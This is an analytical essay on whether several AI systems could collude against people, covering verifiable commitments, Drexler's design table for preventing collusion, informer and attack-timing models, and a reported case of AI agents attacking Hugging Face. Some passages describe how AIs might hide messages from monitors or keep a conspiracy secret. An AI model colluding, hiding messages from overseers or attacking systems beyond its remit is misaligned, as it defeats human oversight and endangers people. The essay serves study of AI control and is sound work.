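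He thought people would be left out because they can't verify what a superintelligence will do. In one of his examples, an AI that wants to make staples designs machines for people, and an AI that wants to make paperclips checks the designs. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. A checker that could confirm this commitment by reading the designer's code would have good reason to accept. People can't read either program well enough to take part in such a deal or to notice it.

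Much of the argument depends on this ability to verify commitments, which Yudkowsky himself did not expect of AIs at a human level of intelligence. Without it, an AI checking another's commitment would have only a promise from a system with different goals. The ability might also help people indirectly, because if a few of the 20 AIs cared about human survival, they could use it to find one another and form their own alliance. Their other differences might cancel out. If one wanted to preserve people but make them happier and another wanted to preserve them but remove their pleasure, the natural compromise would be to leave people as they are. But this requires some of the AIs to care about people, and people would still depend on a bargain they had no part in making.

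### The party that negotiates too slowly

Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that AIs hostile to one another could ally against people without reading each other's code. They would only need to negotiate with one another faster than people could negotiate with any of them.

He described a tribe that two rival colonial powers have just discovered. The powers hate each other, so the tribe offers to guide one of them to valuable resources and lead the other into a trap, in return for protection. The offer is good, and the first power considers it seriously. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its rival many times to bargain about territory and trade. It hints at the tribe's offer to win a concession, which makes the rival suspicious and the trap less likely to work. Eventually the rival learns of the offer and makes a better one. The two powers make a deal that harms the tribe, although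 neither planned to at the start.

This account doesn't require exotic abilities, and AI systems can already exchange messages much faster than people. But it explains why the slower party would get a bad deal better than why that party would get nothing. If the tribe could have sunk both powers' ships, the powers would have had to keep it satisfied. People have similar leverage over AI as long as they control the electricity and the computers.

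Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion from history. European countries fought one another constantly, yet they divided much of the world between them more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo imagined a Native American who expected the treaties and alliances that kept the peace among Europeans to protect his own people too. That expectation would have been disastrously wrong. He thought AIs with different designs, goals and owners might likewise compete or even fight, and still reach an agreement that excluded people.

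Kokotajlo later co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Millidge (2026) writes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that the leading American AI in that scenario either takes over the world alone or forms a coalition with its Chinese rival and splits the world with it.

The European conquests are weak evidence that rivals coordinate well, because a power with better weapons could often win without help from another, and the Europeans never stopped fighting among themselves. They do support the claim that rivalry among powerful groups does not protect weaker ones. That is a reason to doubt that competition between AIs would keep people safe, even if the AIs turn out to be mediocre at cooperation.

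### Reasons to expect failure

Jonathan Paulson asked in 2023 why anyone should expect AIs to coordinate well. Intelligence alone is not a good reason to expect this, since rational players both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Goedecke argues that defection depends on incentives, and that clever agents may be quicker to see the case for it. His example is John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, whose reasoning led him to favour attacking the Soviet Union as early as possible.

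However, Yudkowsky assumes that AIs can make commitments others can check, which gives them different incentives from players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether intelligence will give agents better ways to enforce a deal than about whether it makes them cooperative.

Many sceptics expect the goals of AI systems to be as varied as those of the people and companies that use them. An advertising agent in the United States and a military agent in China might trade if both gained from it, but they would have little reason to help each other seize power. If one group of AIs tried to take over, many other AIs and nearly all human organisations would probably resist, because they would be better off under the existing order than in a world run by that group.

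In a 2026 version of this view, Millidge argues that if defending against an attack is about as easy as making one, a population with enough AIs that share human values could contain a rogue AI, much as societies contain criminals. Millidge also expects AIs to form coalitions against any one of them that looks likely to dominate the rest, so alliances would protect the balance of power as well as threaten it.

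The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several superintelligences would probably be safer than one. They suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. A single dominant AI would then have a one in ten chance of being safe. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side, and people could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. They hold this view tentatively, because a long war among the AIs could kill human bystanders.

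With 20 AIs, the chance that at least one shares human values would be 88 per cent if each AI's values were independent of the others'. But they may not be independent, because developers train their systems in similar ways, and a method that goes wrong could affect all 20 at once. Two friendly AIs among 20 would also be little help if the other 18 allied against them.

AIs can also oppose one another without defending people. Suppose one AI develops a weapon that would kill every person but leave its rivals unharmed. It could use the weapon and then resume competing with the other AIs. They would try to stop it only if they cared about people or still needed them, for instance to run power stations.

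### Keeping AI systems apart by design

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gave the most detailed reply to Yudkowsky. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he argued that developers could prevent collusion by choosing how AI systems work together. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the argument. In his proposal, AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans, people choose a plan with advice from other AIs, and specialised agents carry it out while other systems monitor the work. The table lists the conditions Drexler thinks matter.

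| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | How a developer could arrange the harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Ask several systems for competing answers |
| A plot that survives some refusals | A plot that one refusal ruins | Let any one of several critics raise the alarm |
| Similar systems | Systems with different histories and opposed objectives | Use separate critics whose task is to find faults |
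| Free communication | Few and limited channels | Connect only the parts that need to exchange information |
| Repeated decisions that all can see | Single decisions with little visible | Give an unchanging model one problem at a time |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Train each system only on what its task needs |

The fifth row describes the opposite of the conditions that let sellers keep prices high. If a system makes one decision and remembers nothing afterwards, its partners can't reward it for loyalty or punish it for cheating.

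The first two rows need to be considered together. Suppose each of ten AIs has an independent 50 per cent chance of joining a plot. If a single refusal would stop the plot, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of going ahead. If five members are enough to carry it out, the chance is 62 per cent. With 20 AIs, the chance falls to about one in a million if a single refusal would stop the plot, but rises to 99 per cent if five members are enough. Adding AIs therefore makes a plot less likely if any one of them can stop it, and more likely if a few can carry it out by themselves. Dictators have a similar reason to keep their inner circles small, since a rebel in a large circle has more people to recruit from.

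The calculation also assumes that the AIs decide separately. Copies of one model may all make the same choice, so the chance that they all join could be close to 50 per cent however many there are. Drexler accepted that developers must often treat copies as a single source of information. He suggested denying copies a shared clock, so that they can't time their actions together, and rerunning them from saved points to see how they act when circumstances change. Deceiving anyone would be risky for an AI that might be in a test.

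Ruthenis doubted that limiting communication channels would prevent AIs from coordinating. Two AIs could hide messages in unusual phrasing or odd choices in computer code, which only another very capable system would notice. Developers could reward a third AI for exposing these messages, but the first one it decoded might persuade it to join the other two.

Many commercial systems also lack the features in Drexler's table. Companies connect AI agents to the internet because that makes them useful, and models trained on much of the same text share a great deal of knowledge. Drexler replied that he had claimed only that some safe arrangements exist, so a list of unsafe ones does not refute him. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks collusion is inevitable, but it leaves open whether developers would use the safe arrangements.

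He thought companies would have ordinary reasons to take this precaution, since competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers. To that extent, a company can keep it without falling behind its rivals. Limits on memory and communication would probably put a company at a disadvantage, because an agent that works for days needs both. These are the precautions companies would be most likely to drop in a race.

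Yudkowsky conceded that developers might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asked how those AIs could stop someone else from destroying the world with stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that they could help people build defences first, by planning attacks in simulations and working out how to block them. Defenders could then gather far more physical resources than any later attacker. This might work, but it needs time and a lead over less careful developers, and competition tends to reduce both.

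### Undercutting an alliance

The argument that outsiders undo any agreement applies only in part to an alliance of AIs. It favours the sceptics, because if sellers can't hold a price against one competitor, AIs should find it even harder to hold together a conspiracy. Its four premises are that each agent gains by cheating or staying out, that nobody can bind or exclude outsiders, that outsiders can make the agreement unprofitable, and that members then leave or lose out to competitors.

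Customers will always reward a seller that undercuts a cartel, because they want to pay less, but an AI that betrays an alliance usually needs somebody to offer it a reward. Suppose four AIs could seize resources worth 100 and share them equally, with an 80 per cent chance of success if none of them informs. Each AI's expected share is 20. If one informs, people shut down the other three and reward the informer. An AI that fully trusts its partners not to inform will therefore do so itself only if the reward is more than 20.

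Rivals would find that kind of trust hard to establish. If each of the other three has a 10 per cent chance of informing, the chance that none does is 73 per cent, and membership is worth only 14.6. In an alliance of ten, each member's share is smaller and nine others might inform, so membership is worth about 3.1. A reward of 4 would then be enough to break the alliance, which supports Drexler's preference for many systems.

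The reward has to be believable and large enough, though. An AI may doubt that people will keep a promise to a system they have just learned was plotting, or it may want more than people could offer. An AI content with modest resources is much easier to win over than one that wants as much of the universe as possible.

Outsiders are also more dangerous to an alliance than to a cartel in one respect, because they need no resources to do serious damage. An AI can wreck a conspiracy with a single message if it knows about the plot and the people it tells can still act, while a vending machine that holds only 40 cans can do limited damage to its competitors' agreement. Members therefore have to keep outsiders from finding out and impostors from getting in. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents came to suspect an impostor among them. Goedecke attributes their suspicion to a shared message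 board where anyone could post.

But an outsider can threaten the alliance only until the alliance wins. Even after a cartel has kept its price up for a year, a newcomer can still open a shop and charge less. An alliance that has taken control of the world's computers can switch the outsider off and prevent anyone from building another. The argument depends on nobody being able to exclude outsiders, so it fails once the alliance has that control.

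How long the outsider has depends on the balance between attack and defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first AI that tries to disable a second before the second can protect itself. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If the second AI is about 15 days behind, needs 3 days to prepare a defence and faces an attack that takes 30 days, it is ready on day 18. Allowing for some uncertainty in each figure, they put the chance that the first AI ends up alone at about 0.3 per cent. With a lag of 60 days and an attack time of 6, it is close to 100 per cent.

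A secret alliance has an extra advantage in this model, because an outsider can't start defending itself until it notices the threat. An AI that needed 3 days to mount a defense and discovered the plot on day 28 of 30 would be too late, even if it were as capable as the attackers. Cyberattacks may leave especially little time. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the attacker usually wins at low levels of effort. Defenders do better when they have the resources to find and fix nearly all the flaws.

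Once an alliance has defeated everyone outside it, its members have a new reason to cheat, because there may be no later chance to punish a partner that takes everything. An AI that expects to be betrayed may therefore refuse to join. In the earlier example of two AIs, the alliance had an 80 per cent chance of overpowering people. If the weaker AI expects only a one-in-five chance of beating its partner afterwards, its chance of ending up in control is 16 per cent, less than the 20 per cent it had by acting separately. The partners could avoid this problem by merging or by building a successor that both trust, if they are able to.

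This makes lasting alliances harder, but it gives people only limited protection. A weaker AI that expected people to shut it down would accept a 16 per cent chance, because it would otherwise have none. The alliance would need to last only until people had lost, and the partners could fight each other later.

| Premise | Price agreement | Alliance before it wins | Alliance after it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
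| Each agent gains by cheating or staying out | Customers reward the defector | True if someone offers a believable reward, or if the defector prefers things as they are | Members may gain by attacking one another |
| Nobody can bind or exclude outsiders | Usually true | True, though secrecy may keep outsiders from acting | False |
| Outsiders can make the agreement unprofitable | True if they can serve enough customers | True if one report can stop the plot | False |
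| Members leave or lose out to competitors | Can happen at any time | True if members expect failure | Only through fighting among the members |

### Wanting coordination and fearing it

The ability to keep agreements could help AI agents avoid a race to the bottom, but it could also help them collude when they are supposed to check one another's work. Both require much the same skills, such as predicting a partner, making a believable promise and noticing when somebody breaks one. Improving these skills should therefore make both outcomes more likely.

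Relying on rivalry between AIs for safety carries its own risk. Millidge points out that competition may gradually remove the human-friendly AIs that are supposed to contain the others. An AI that devotes part of its effort to helping people grows more slowly than one that devotes everything to expansion, so it controls a shrinking share of the resources. An arrangement that depends on AIs not coordinating could therefore be safe at first and become less so each year. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* raises the opposite danger, that rivals could attack a project first merely because they expect it to take over.

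Better coordination would not necessarily preserve the standards that people care about either. Agents keep an agreement because it benefits them. If refunds cost sellers money and buyers can't tell which sellers give them, a group of sellers might agree to stop giving refunds. Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences would presumably avoid wasteful contests with one another, but that would not help people whose interests the AIs had left out.

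Agents that do only what their owners want still face the problem. Goedecke argues that the race would then be between the people who write their instructions. Two companies that can't trust each other to keep a standard will probably tell their agents to prepare for the other company to drop it.

Agents could also be good at stopping races but bad at conspiring against people, or the reverse. To stop a race, nearly every competitor and everyone who enters later must keep to a burdensome standard indefinitely. A conspiracy against people might need only a few members and might have to hold together only once, so it looks easier. Kokotajlo's Europeans coordinated in this harmful way, dividing other people's land while they continued to fight one another.

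The need for secrecy makes harmful coordination harder. Agents that agree to be honest with customers can do so openly, sign contracts that courts will enforce, and ask a marketplace to exclude anyone who cheats. Conspirators can do none of this, and they have to worry about informers. If people can still observe AI systems and enforce rules on them, they can therefore make useful coordination considerably easier than harmful coordination. That advantage lasts only until AIs can enforce their own deals as reliably as a court can.

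Training may also help separate the ability to collude from the willingness to do it. Claude Opus 5.5's refusals to fix vending machine prices suggest that a model can recognise an opportunity to collude and still decline it. But a vending machine contest involves small stakes and an offence that appears in every model's training data. It is much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do if a partner whose promises it could check offered it a share of something large.

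The same tools often serve both helpful and harmful coordination. Anthropic proposed a shared forum so that agents could agree on fair rules for a job queue, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves on a shared message board.
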